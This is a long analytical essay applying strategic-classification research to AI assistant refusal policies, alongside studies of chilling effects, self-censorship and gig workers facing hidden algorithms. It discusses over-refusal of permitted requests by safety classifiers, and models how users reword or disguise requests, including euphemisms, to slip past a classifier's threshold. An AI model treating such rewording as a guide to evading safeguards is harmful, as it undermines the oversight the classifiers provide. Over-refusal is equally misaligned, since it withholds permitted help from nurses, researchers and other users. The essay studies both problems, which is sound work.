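Suppose an assistant gives every request a risk score between 0 and 1 and refuses those above 0.5. An answer gives the user a benefit of 1. Users can lower a request's score by rewording it, but on the same scale this takes effort equal to 4 times the reduction, so lowering the score by 0.1 takes 0.4. Users will therefore lower a score by up to 0.25 to get an answer. If scores are spread evenly, the assistant answers every request with an original score of up to 0.75, although the company meant to refuse a third of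 them.

A company that foresees this can set the limit at 0.25 instead. Rewording a request to reach that limit is just worthwhile for a user who starts at 0.5, but not for one who starts any higher. The assistant now answers exactly the requests that the company wanted it to answer. But a user with a harmless request that scores 0.4, which needed no rewording before, now has to lower its score by 0.15, which takes an effort of 0.6.

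Real costs are more complicated than this. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. When costs can take any form, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) has since shown that people's reactions can make a learnable kind of rule impossible to learn from examples, even when the costs are very simple. So a company may know that users will adapt but still be unable to work out the right margin.

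### What a stricter limit costs honest people

Hardt and colleagues judged a rule by its accuracy. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) added a second measure, social burden, which is the average cost of getting accepted for people who deserve to be. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, an institution that gains accuracy by guarding against gaming always increases this burden.

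The assistant example shows how the two measures change together. The table assumes that users' original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the policy is meant to allow everything up to 0.5.

| Limit | Requests answered that the policy meant to refuse, as a share of all requests | Cost to a user who starts at 0.4 | Average cost over all permitted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
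| 0.40 | 15% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the share of wrongly answered requests by ten percentage points and adds only 0.04 to the average cost. The last step, from 0.3 to 0.25, cuts that share by five points and adds 0.09 to the cost. The most accurate rule is therefore a poor choice unless the remaining mistakes are very harmful. In many cases, Milli and colleagues recommend an intermediate limit, chosen according to what is at stake.

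They also suggest that an institution could tighten its limit gradually, since people need time to learn how to game it. Their example is a group of self-published romance authors who traded tips about Amazon's book recommendations in private chats. Until such tips spread, a strict limit burdens honest people to prevent gaming that few people know how to do.

Anthropic's safety margin is comparable to the lower limits in the table. The company could justify a high burden on biologists and nurses more easily than a lender could justify one on borrowers, because helping someone make a biological weapon would be far worse than granting a bad loan.

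Besides moving the limit, developers can improve the classifier so that it gives harmless requests lower scores. If retraining brought the user at 0.4 down to 0.2, that user would not need to adjust anything, even under the strictest limit in the table. Anthropic tried to make this kind of improvement in its August update to its biology classifier.

The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and two users have the same harmless question, which scores 0.45. One writes fluent English and can reword it with 0.8 units of effort. The other is writing in a second language and would need 50% more effort, or 1.2 units, which is more than the answer is worth, so they give up. Milli and colleagues proved that when one group needs more effort to make the same changes, each tightening of the limit either widens the gap in burden between the groups or leaves it unchanged.

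A group can also be at a disadvantage because the system scores its honest members as riskier. Using 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the score needed for a loan would therefore increase the extra burden on black borrowers. The scores were real, but the researchers had to assume how much effort or money it takes to gain a point, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

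### When people guess the limit wrongly

So far, everyone in the example knows the limit. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy could prevent gaming for long, because information gets out and outsiders can learn a rule by watching the decisions it produces. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people learn the rule imperfectly.

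Suppose the limit is 0.25 but a user believes it is 0.4. Their request starts at 0.45, so they reword it until it scores 0.4. This takes 0.2 in effort, and the request is still refused. A user who knew the real limit would have put in 0.8 in effort for an answer worth 1. The company also loses, because it meant its policy to allow a request that originally scored 0.45.

If all users made this mistake, nobody would lower a score below 0.4, and the assistant would refuse every request that started between 0.25 and 0.5, which is half of the requests the policy was meant to allow. It would get a quarter of all requests wrong, whereas it would make no mistakes if the limit were published. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it, which here is 25 percentage points.

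The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy helps. Suppose the company leaves the limit at 0.5, with no margin for gaming. If users knew this, everyone up to 0.75 would get an answer. If they wrongly believe the limit is 0.6, they stop rewording at 0.6 and the assistant correctly refuses them. Secrecy can therefore have some of the effect of a strict limit, but a company that uses both may refuse many of the people it wanted to help. Ghalme and colleagues describe such a company as optimistic, because it designs a rule for people who know it and then hides it from them.

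They also worked out a condition under which secrecy is certain to hurt the operator. It compares two numbers:

- the share of people whose result changes because they guessed the rule wrongly
- the error rate the same rule would have if everyone knew it.

Secrecy increases the operator's errors whenever the share of people whose result it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. For example, suppose a published rule would get 5 per cent of cases wrong, and hiding it changes the result for 12 per cent of people. In this model, all of those people are rejected instead of accepted. The published rule would have accepted at most 5 per cent of people wrongly, so at least 7 of the 12 points must be people it would have accepted correctly. Secrecy therefore corrects at most 5 points of error and adds at least 7. Below the threshold, secrecy may help or hurt, depending on which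 people guess wrongly.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. They trained a rule to resist gaming and simulated applicants who had to infer it from other applicants' results. Hiding the rule raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few results, and by about 4 points even when each applicant saw 4,096. Many of these applicants moved in the right direction but stopped just short of approval. Small errors matter here because each improvement takes effort, so applicants aim to clear the threshold by as little as possible.

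The simulation also used Prosper's social network to show how contacts might affect an applicant's guess. One well-connected applicant correctly saw that no change was necessary. Another made needless changes because the lender had rejected most of the applicant's contacts. A third, misled in the same way, changed an application that would have succeeded into one that failed. Two more missed loans they could have got, one because they changed too little and the other because they wrongly decided that the change wasn't worth making.

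The applicants' attempts to game the system were simulated, so the loan figures do not show how often real borrowers make these mistakes. The figures do help explain why it matters whom people learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research in which people learn about a rule only from others like themselves, and some groups get worse results because they have worse examples to learn from. The vlogger who could not afford to join the Internet Creators Guild was at the same kind of disadvantage.

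### Rewording a request to an assistant

An Airbnb host who guesses wrongly may lose weeks of bookings before suspecting it, while the assistant user who stopped at 0.4 finds out in seconds and can try again at 0.35, then 0.3, then 0.25, where the assistant answers. The rewording takes 0.8 in total, the same as if the user had known the limit, and the user loses only the time spent on three refusals. When trying again is this easy, a hidden limit harms an honest user much less than it harmed the loan applicants, who had one chance each.

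The calculation changes if refusals count against an account. Suppose each one adds a risk of restriction that the user counts as a burden of 0.1. Three refusals then raise the total burden to 1.1, which is more than the answer is worth, so a user who expected three refusals would not start. Casual users of an assistant could therefore reword their requests a lot while professionals who depend on their accounts reword very little, even if both groups had the same theory about its rules.

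Falling back to a weaker model gives users less reason to reword than refusing outright. If the weaker model's answer is worth 0.6, the stronger model's answer adds only 0.4, which is enough to justify lowering the score by 0.1. The company could then set the limit at 0.4 instead of 0.25 and still discourage everyone with a score above 0.5 from rewording. This works only if the weaker model can safely handle the requests it receives. People who depend on the stronger model still have nearly as much reason to reword as they would after a refusal.

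Easy retries also help people with forbidden requests. A company can make persistent probing harder by looking for patterns across many requests, but a nurse who cannot tell which requests the company forbids may stop after one refusal.

Users may also reword in the wrong direction. In the model, they know how to lower the score and misjudge only how far it has to fall. The cyber defence study suggests that stating one's authorisation may sometimes make a refusal more likely. If so, an honest user who states it would be like the applicant who spoiled a good application. Random variation in the assistant's answers also makes it harder for users to tell whether a rewording helped.

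These predictions come from a simplified theory, which the researchers tested on spam, loans and credit scores. Milli and colleagues themselves doubt that people respond as precisely as the model assumes. To apply the theory to assistants with any confidence, researchers would need to measure how many people reword after a refusal, how many attempts they make and what they change.

### Clarifying a request and disguising one

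In the basic model, changing a request never changes whether it deserves an answer. A nurse who adds a relevant fact and an attacker who hides a purpose are therefore both treated as people making an effort to lower a score. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives an example of the honest case. A platform's filter wrongly flags a harmless post as offensive, and the person who wrote it has to put effort into editing it before the filter correctly classifies it as harmless.

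Clarifying a request means describing what one needs more truthfully or exactly. The nurse might explain that the question is about treating a patient and ask which symptoms need urgent attention. The developer might ask how to repair a flaw instead of how an attacker would use it, if a repair is all they need. Disguising a forbidden request means hiding what one wants while still trying to get it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the company would still allow the answer if it knew everything the user knows about the request. Unlike the nurse, someone planning a poisoning would have reason to object to that test.

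Coded words are harder to classify, because the creators who use them disguise something that the rules allow. An assistant user could do the same by replacing a medical term with a euphemism. This might get past a crude filter, but an assistant that misunderstands the euphemism may give the nurse a wrong or vague answer, whereas TikTok viewers can usually guess what a creator means. If many people with harmless questions used such words, the company would also face a harder choice between training its classifier to flag them, which would block more honest users, and ignoring them, which could help people with harmful questions get past the filter.

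A filter works best when it relies on things that are easy for honest people to show and hard for others to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing its link to malicious software defeats the purpose of sending it. Rules that accounted for how hard or self-defeating each change would be were more accurate than a standard classifier, even with a small amount of gaming and even when the researchers had somewhat misjudged this.

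For an assistant, the content of the answer may play the same role as the link. Someone who wants instructions for an attack can change the question in many ways, but the reply must still contain the instructions, and a classifier can look for them there. Verified access applies the same idea to people, since a criminal would have to forge the professional credentials that a security firm already has.

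## Self-censorship and complying in advance

Instead of rewording a request, people can respond to a hidden rule by asking for less or not asking at all. Platform workers often do this to obey a rule they only suspect. Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2021) call this anticipatory compliance in *Pacifying the Algorithm*. They analysed 12,294 comments from an online community of digital freelancers. To avoid trouble with the algorithm, freelancers undervalued their work, tried not to draw attention, limited their outreach to clients and restrained their emotions.

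Undercharging is partly a reasonable precaution for freelancers on Upwork. A bad contract lowers a freelancer's score, and a client who paid very little may be slower to complain. But better-paid jobs count more toward the score, so good reviews on underpriced jobs may raise it less.

It is harder to tell whether avoiding the platform's attention works, since workers might not have been penalized anyway. Freelancers who approach fewer clients also miss jobs they could have won, and they can't see how many. Staying calm with a rude client is different, since most people would do the same under a human manager, and clients benefit.

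Bucher and colleagues argue that this behavior is extra work, and that freelancers help create the algorithm's power by complying with rules it may not have. The comments are good evidence of the extra work. They can't show whether the feared penalties exist, or how many freelancers behave this way, because worried people probably post more.

Renkai Ma and Yubo Kou have described YouTubers who also censor themselves, avoiding topics that might lose them advertising. A creator who loses income on a published video, as some people who film the police did in 2026, can show others which video it was. If the creator drops the subject before filming, there is no video to show, and viewers do not know they have missed anything.

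### Wikipedia after the surveillance revelations

Comments and interviews show only what people say they avoid, so to measure actual avoidance, researchers need a record of behaviour from before and after people learned of a risk. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) uses Wikipedia's page counts as that record. In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism remained legal, so a fall in readers could be a chilling effect.

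Penney chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a list the US government used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in total. He then fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after. The gap between the lines in June 2013 measures the immediate effect, and a change in slope suggests a lasting one.

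| Measure | Fall in views |
|---|---|
| Average month after June 2013, compared with average month before | 19% |
| Immediate drop, all 48 articles, as a share of May's views | 34% |
| Immediate drop without the article on Hamas | 24% |
| Immediate drop across all of English Wikipedia | About 15% |

The Hamas article distorted the results because its views rose during wars in Gaza, to about 930,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. With that article excluded, the drop was about nine percentage points larger than the drop across Wikipedia as a whole. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

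In an earlier draft, Penney compared the 31 most sensitive articles with articles about security agencies, which people would have less reason to avoid reading. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 27 per cent in June, while views of the agency articles hardly changed.

The study later became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The US Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine it. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May. The revelations cannot have caused a fall that began before them. Penney's method allowed for only one change, in June, so it could count the end of a surge of interest in bombs as an effect of surveillance. Penney replied that a change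 in June fitted the data better than one in a neighbouring month, but Salzberg noted that this does not show there was only one change.

Salzberg also objected that the counts for these articles left out mobile views. The mobile share of Wikipedia's views rose from about 12 per cent to 32 per cent over the period. If total readership had stayed the same, that alone would have cut desktop views by nearly a quarter. But people moved to phones gradually, so the move explains the downward trend better than it explains a sudden drop. Leaving out mobile views also makes the comparison with Wikipedia as a whole less reliable, because the figure for the whole site included them. Wikipedia tends to lose readers in the summer, when students are on holiday, and Penney did not adjust for this.

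Salzberg extended the data, made a rough correction for mobile use, and found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier levels. He was working for the defendant, but anyone with the page counts can check his point about April. The evidence for a lasting chilling effect is therefore weak. A smaller, shorter effect remains plausible and would fit other research that Penney cites. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the revelations, and Sören Preibusch found that changes in privacy behaviour "faded quickly".

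Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That is below the midpoint, so the typical respondent was only mildly reluctant, though Penney takes it as a sign that surveillance would deter people. A fall of a few per cent in readership could come from a minority who were much more worried.

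### When holding back makes sense

How freely people speak depends on what they want to say and what they think will happen if they say it. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) modeled this mathematically in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*. In their model, an authority, such as a government or a social media platform, sets rules, and each person decides how much to express. They designed the model for political dissent, but it can also describe a person deciding how much to ask for.

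| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Desired expression (δ) | How far the person would go if there were no risk, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Tolerance (τ) | The most the authority allows without punishment | 0.3 |
| Surveillance (ν) | The chance that the authority notices even the mildest expression | 0.5 |
| Severity (ψ) | The size of the punishment | 0.1 or 1 |
| Boldness (β) | How much the person values expressing themselves, compared with avoiding punishment | 2 |

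The authority is more likely to notice stronger expression: a person who expresses an amount *a* is noticed with probability ν + (1 − ν)*a*. The person's payoff is β(1 − δ + *a*), minus any punishment they expect. In the uniform case, the authority punishes everyone it catches above the limit equally, however far they exceeded it.

The person in the example wants 0.6. Going that far gives a payoff of 2 × 1 = 2, with a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of punishment. Holding back to the limit of 0.3 is safe and gives 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Stopping in between never beats both.

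| Severity | Payoff from going to 0.6 | Payoff from holding back to 0.3 | Threshold for defiance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.92 | 1.4 | 0.33 | Ask in full |
| 1 | 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.73 | Hold back to 0.3 |

A person will accept the risk when their desired expression is above a threshold, which Daymude and colleagues show equals (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ), provided that β is greater than (1 − ν)ψ. At a severity (ψ) of 0.1, the threshold is 0.65 / 1.95, or 0.33. The person wants 0.6, so they ask in full. At a severity of 1, the threshold rises to 1.1 / 1.5, or 0.73, and the same person holds back. The switch happens when the severity passes 0.75, with no change in the person's wishes or boldness.

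More surveillance can also make people hold back, even if the punishment stays the same. At a severity of 0.7, the person would still ask in full, for a payoff of 1.44. If the authority noticed everything, the payoff from asking in full would fall to 1.3 and they would hold back. Penney was looking for this kind of response, since the revelations told people more about surveillance without changing what they were allowed to read.

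A flat punishment silences moderate people first. At a severity of 1, someone who wants 0.8 goes ahead, because holding back would mean giving up too much. The pattern reverses if the punishment grows with the offence. If the authority multiplies a severity of 2 by the distance above the limit, someone who wants 0.6 asks for all of it, while someone who wants 0.9 asks for only 0.65, which still breaks the rule.

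So far, the person has held back from something the authority forbids. A chilling effect, in which people give up something permitted, requires a mistake about the rules. Daymude and colleagues show that the same formulas apply when people have to guess the limit, the surveillance and the severity. Suppose someone wants 0.3, which is allowed, but believes the limit is 0.1 and the severity is 1. Their threshold is 0.7 / 1.5, or 0.47, so they hold back to 0.1. They give up two thirds of what they wanted because of a rule that doesn't exist, like a freelancer who stops approaching clients for fear of a penalty that no platform imposes.

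In another part of the model, the authority learns. It begins with a moderate policy, makes small random changes and keeps those that reduce the burden of dissent and punishment. In one simulation with 100,000 people, the authority at first tolerated more and more dissent, because punishing nearly everyone was too great a burden. It then lowered its tolerance step by step while increasing surveillance and the severity of punishment. People reduced their dissent a little at a time to stay within the limit, until there was almost none left and little need for punishment. When people were bold enough from the start, the authority usually ended up tolerating nearly everything.

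The model gives some support to the claim that freelancers help create the algorithm's power, since early compliance makes stricter rules easier to enforce. But the authority in the model wants as little dissent as possible. Upwork, by contrast, earns money when freelancers win work, and an AI company has no comparable reason to permit fewer questions. The model's account of individual choices therefore applies more readily to these cases than its account of the authority.

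### Applying the model to assistants

Daymude and colleagues do not discuss AI assistants, so applying their model to assistants is an extrapolation. A refusal alone is a small penalty, perhaps like the severity of 0.1, because the user can try something else within seconds. A restricted account is a large penalty for someone who needs it for work. Under the model, a casual user would ask in full and a professional who fears a restriction would hold back, even if both want the same thing and have the same beliefs about the limit.

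An assistant's filters can check every request, so surveillance may be close to 1. The threshold then simplifies to τ + ψ/β, which is 0.35 for the small penalty and 0.8 for the large one. Both choices stay the same.

The model also fits assistants less well because a punished protester has still said what they wanted to say, while a user who is refused doesn't get an answer. To account for this, suppose the user can make the full request first and then the milder one if the assistant refuses. Success with the full request is still worth 2, failure is worth 1.4 minus the penalty ψ, and making only the milder request is worth 1.4. Trying the full request first is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than ψ / (0.6 + ψ).

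With a penalty of 0.1, asking is worthwhile if the chance of an answer is above about 14 per cent, but with a penalty of 1 the chance has to be above 62.5 per cent. A nurse using a chat app could therefore sensibly ask even when expecting a refusal. A developer who expects an answer half the time, but thinks that each refusal puts a whole team's access at risk, would do better not to ask. The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody chooses this precisely, but with other numbers it would still be true that a larger penalty means the user needs a better chance of an answer.

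A wrong belief can sustain itself here too, as it could for the Airbnb host who was wary of the dispute system. A user who thinks a request has a 10 per cent chance of success won't make it, even when the penalty is small, and so never learns that the chance was really 90 per cent.

### Questions about reproductive health

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, a subject where the wrong person seeing a question could do real damage. All were assigned female at birth, and four were non-binary. Half lived in states that ban abortion and half in states where it is legal, so the researchers could compare people who faced different legal risks.

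Most participants were not especially cautious. Fifteen felt comfortable or neutral about using chatbots for the subject in general, and 11 had shared personal details such as symptoms or menstrual cycle dates. But 15 had also deliberately left something out. One participant in Texas kept her questions vague to avoid telling the chatbot her age, location and cycle length. She accepted that she was "getting general information in return", which she knew would be less useful.

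One participant wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but said, "I didn't because I didn't want to share that". She lived in Tennessee, where abortion is banned. In the screening survey she rated her concern about privacy at only 2 out of 10, so a survey of general concern would probably have missed her. Another participant, who rated hers at 9, asked about period cramps, but only from a separate account, in a private browser window and through a VPN (a service that hides a user's location).

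The topic of abortion changed people's answers most. In states with bans, two participants had used or would use a chatbot to ask about it, and six said they would avoid it because of the legal risk. In states without bans, five would use one and four would not. The groups are tiny, but the difference is in the direction the model predicts, since the possible punishment is much more severe where abortion is illegal. Some people in states without bans were cautious too. One did not feel at risk now but pointed out that courts could demand old records.

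Participants did not need correct theories to act this way. Some thought that certain prompts might act as red flags, or that the system would notice an internet address in Texas. They drew on news about period-tracking apps and police requests for search histories, and one said of chatbot companies that "we haven't really seen a case like that yet". Fifteen believed that a company would probably keep copies of conversations they had deleted. Like the drivers who fear declining trips, they filled gaps in their knowledge with the closest example they had.

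Kaleva and colleagues recruited only people who had used chatbots for this purpose, which excluded anyone who had been too worried to start. People may also overstate their caution in interviews. Penney reviews earlier research which found that people tend to express more concern about privacy than their behaviour suggests, a pattern called the privacy paradox. Most of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed had told a chatbot intimate things. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people sometimes withhold particular questions and details, but they give little indication of how often this happens.

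### Fear of refusal and fear of exposure

Some people don't ask an assistant a question because they expect it to refuse and don't want to waste time. Others expect an answer but worry about who might later see the question. The interviews include both reasons. In the states where abortion is legal, some participants who would not ask about it thought a chatbot would in effect refuse, for example by telling them to see a doctor. In the states with bans, participants mostly talked about the police and the courts.

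| | Fear of refusal | Fear of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | No answer, or a weaker one | Someone else learns what the person asked |
| Possible source | The model or a safety classifier | Police, employers, relatives, advertisers or hackers |
| When the person finds out | Usually within seconds | Possibly years later, or never |
| Whether asking tests the fear | Yes, if a refusal carries no further penalty | No, because asking creates the record |
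| What might reduce it | A more permissive or clearer refusal policy | Keeping less data, or stronger legal protection |

A helpful answer can relieve the first fear without relieving the second. Someone who asks about miscarriage and gets a helpful reply learns that the assistant will discuss it, but still does not know where the conversation will end up. A friendlier assistant could even increase users' exposure. One participant said ChatGPT was the only source that "would proactively ask me for information", and several said the intimate tone of a chat made them share more.

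Legal scholars have drawn a similar distinction. Penney contrasts Frederick Schauer, who attributed chilling effects mainly to fear of legal punishment, with Daniel Solove, who emphasised later harms such as embarrassment or being labelled a deviant. Penney thinks Solove's account fits Wikipedia better, because there was little sign of anyone being prosecuted for reading an article. With abortion, people in some states have reason to fear both legal punishment and the harms Solove describes.

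Account restrictions combine the two fears, because the user worries about a refusal and also about the record of it. Verified access reduces the fear of refusal but increases the fear of being recorded. A security researcher who joins Anthropic's programme can expect fewer refusals, but has to prove who they are and normally has to let the company keep their data. That suits someone whose work is openly known, but it would poorly suit the woman who wanted to ask about miscarriage, even if a comparable programme for health questions existed.

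People may also change what they write to make a good impression. In experiments published in PNAS in 2025, Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse found that people who expected an AI system to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions, apparently because they believed an AI would value this. The experiments show that a belief about an AI's preferences can change behaviour even without any refusal or leak.

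But being assessed for a job, for example, is more like competing for search rank on Airbnb than like asking a chatbot a question, because the applicant wants to be chosen. A user who wants to know how a toxin works has less reason to appear analytical, unless they think the assistant is judging whether they deserve an answer. A user who adds credentials or removes signs of distress before asking may think this. The experiments make this plausible, but they don't show that it is common among assistant users.

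### Requests that were never typed

A company can count the requests its assistant refuses, but it can't count the questions people decided not to type, because those never appear in its logs. Softened requests do appear, but they look like any other mild question. Surveillance researchers have the same difficulty, which the Benton Institute's *Snowden’s disclosures about NSA spying had a scary effect on free speech* describes as having to count "all the conversations that weren’t had".

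The missing requests can also make the recorded ones misleading. Suppose 1,000 people each have a permitted question. Of these questions, 200 sound risky, and the filter mistakenly refuses 40 per cent of them, but only 2.5 per cent of the other 800. If everyone asks, the filter mistakenly refuses 80 + 20 = 100 questions, a rate of 10 per cent, and 900 people get answers.

Now suppose 150 of the 200 people with risky-sounding questions hear about the filter and decide not to ask. The assistant receives 850 requests and refuses 20 + 20 = 40 of them, or 4.7 per cent. The rate of mistaken refusals has more than halved, although the filter is the same and only 810 people get answers. A company that looked only at its refusal rate would think things had improved. The fall in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August came from its own tests, so it does not have this problem, but a fall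 in refusals among ordinary users would be harder to interpret.

Penney's method offers one way round this. Researchers could count all requests on a sensitive subject, including those the assistant answered, before and after the company announced a stricter rule or a newspaper reported that the police had obtained someone's chats. A sudden drop would suggest that people were holding back. The objections to the Wikipedia study show what else such a count would need:

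- several months of data on each side of the event, with an adjustment for seasons and for unrelated news
- figures that include every device and app
- a comparison with similar subjects that the event did not affect, and that had followed the same trend beforehand
- some way to see whether people had taken their questions elsewhere.

A person who stops asking Claude about a subject may be asking ChatGPT, a search engine or a doctor instead. Penney could not tell whether Wikipedia's missing readers had found the same information on another site. The launch of Fable 5 would also make a poor test, because the strict biology filter arrived with a new model, which Anthropic suspended a few days later.

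An experiment could better separate the causes. Researchers could ask volunteers to list things they want to know about topics such as their health or their computer's security, and keep only the questions that the assistant's policy allows. Each volunteer would then use the assistant under randomly assigned conditions. Half would learn that it sometimes refuses such questions by mistake, and half that it rarely does. Within each half, some would learn that the researchers delete every conversation immediately, and the others that a reviewer may read it. The researchers could then compare the questions people asked with their lists to see what they had left out, and whether fear of refusal or fear of being read had more effect.

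The experiment would need nearly 400 people in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 50 per cent in the share of sensitive questions asked, counting one question per person. To test the prediction about severity, researchers could tell a further group that refusals might suspend their access for the rest of the study. The list is a weak point, because someone who is afraid of exposure may not write down their most sensitive question for a researcher either.

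A diary study would disturb people less. Participants would note each time they considered asking an assistant something and decided against it, why they did so, and where they went instead. They could describe the subject in general terms, so the woman in Tennessee could report a health question without mentioning miscarriage. Some people would forget to make entries, and others would start to notice hesitation they had previously overlooked. Recording what users type and then delete would avoid those problems, but it would miss every question they never typed, and people who knew about the recording would have a new reason to hold back.

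## Who experiments, who withdraws and who leaves

*The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) examines what separates people who respond to a hidden rule by experimenting from those who respond by doing less. Hatim Rahman, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, spent more than three years studying a platform where clients hire freelancers. He interviewed people, collected records and observed the platform as a registered user.

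The platform's previous rating system was fairly open. According to Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, it combined clients' scores for each project, with more weight for valuable projects. Freelancers could game this rating, and nearly all of them had close to five stars, so it did little to help clients choose between them. The platform then introduced a new score with secret criteria, and far fewer freelancers got top marks.

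When a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and some fell although nothing seemed to have gone wrong. Even the most successful freelancers could not work out why. One compared the score to a school grade "based on criteria you didn't know about". Freelancers who thought they had found a rule struggled to confirm it, because the algorithm had changed or other people had got different results. Freelancers also had no way to appeal their scores.

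Rahman calls this an "invisible cage", a form of control in which people cannot predict what leads to success or when that will change. Earlier research on ratings had mostly looked at published criteria, which people can try to meet. These freelancers felt just as controlled but did not know what to aim for. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited their activity on the platform, depending on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already fallen.

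Gaskell's summary and Rahman's post for the blog Marxist Sociology are shorter accounts of how these factors combined.

| Freelancer | If the score has fallen | If the score has not fallen | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly rated and dependent on the platform | Experiments to win the score back | Limits activity to protect the score | Gaskell |
| Dependent, at any rating | Tries to take clients off the platform | Open | Rahman's post |
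| Not dependent, at any rating | Looks for work elsewhere | Looks for work elsewhere | Rahman's post |
| Low rated | Open | Open | Neither account treats this group separately |

Gaskell and Rahman differ on what dependent freelancers do when their scores fall. Gaskell writes that the highly rated ones experiment, and treats taking clients off the platform as a way of limiting activity. In Rahman's post, dependent freelancers took clients elsewhere because their scores had fallen, although the platform could suspend them for it. Both accounts could be true of the same person, who might try to repair the score with new clients while moving trusted ones off the platform.

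An example shows why a past setback might matter so much. Suppose clients consider only freelancers who score at least 90, and a new way of working is equally likely to raise or lower a score by five points. A freelancer at 92 can only lose clients by trying it, while one who has dropped to 87 can only regain them. Experimenting therefore makes sense only for the second, even though both know equally little about the algorithm. A freelancer with plenty of other work has little at stake at either score.

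The mathematical model of self-censorship leaves out past losses, and implies that dependent freelancers should be the most cautious because they have the most to lose. Rahman's findings suggest that they are, but only until they lose something they want to recover.

Leaving the platform is also hard, because freelancers who move to another site usually have to start again without their reviews. *How Much Do Platform Workers Value Reviews?* describes a June 2020 experiment in which Upwork freelancers chose between a cash bonus and a positive review. The median freelancer valued one good review at about $49, and less experienced freelancers valued it more. In Rahman's study, freelancers who looked elsewhere found that no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

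Rahman studied one platform and did not randomly assign freelancers to depend on it or to receive lower scores. Those who relied on the platform may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer professional contacts. The predictors plausibly explain the differences he observed, but they need testing elsewhere.

### What workers can do before, during and after a job

The same worker may also have more freedom at one moment than another. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) compared two companies under the pseudonyms RideHail and FindWork. RideHail assigns drivers to passengers, while FindWork lets clients choose freelancers. Cameron drove for RideHail and conducted 107 interviews with 63 drivers. Rahman used FindWork as both a freelancer and a client, interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 clients, and analysed the messages from 200 projects.

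Workers had the most freedom before a job began, when customers could not yet rate them. Drivers phoned passengers on the pretext of confirming the pick-up point, and cancelled if the passenger seemed rude. One driver cancelled because a passenger had written that they were in a rush, which the driver took as a sign of a bad mood and a likely bad rating. Other drivers talked passengers into cancelling, so that the passenger paid a small fee and the cancellation did not count against the driver. One freelancer on FindWork would not start a project without "a promise of 5 stars and a nice review".

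Once a job had started, workers needed the customer's cooperation. A freelancer building a computer game waited until the client was pleased, then suggested closing the contract and opening another, so that one project would earn two ratings. A freelancer who had failed to finish an app offered to refund two hours' pay, then eight, and withheld the code until the client gave five stars. Another cancelled a contract after 20 hours of work, because a client who paid nothing could not leave a rating.

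After the job, workers could do little. Drivers who expected a one-star rating gave the passenger one star too, because they believed the company would then discount the complaint. Workers could also file a dispute, though those on both platforms thought the companies favoured customers. Evidence sometimes helped, as when a driver used video of the trip to successfully contest a passenger's refund request.

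The study shows what workers tried, but not how many tried each tactic or how often it worked. The workers' early freedom depended on the companies not checking what they said to customers. They believed nobody was checking, and Cameron and Rahman found no sign that the companies acted on these conversations. Avoiding bad ratings was still tiring, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022).

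Assistant users probably lose their freedom at a different point than drivers do. A safety classifier can check a request as soon as it arrives, so users have no unmonitored period like the driver's phone call. But after a request fails, they can still reword it, drop it or try another assistant. Their options narrow sharply only if the company restricts their account. This is an inference from how the two systems work, since Cameron and Rahman did not study assistants.

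### Refusals as a natural experiment

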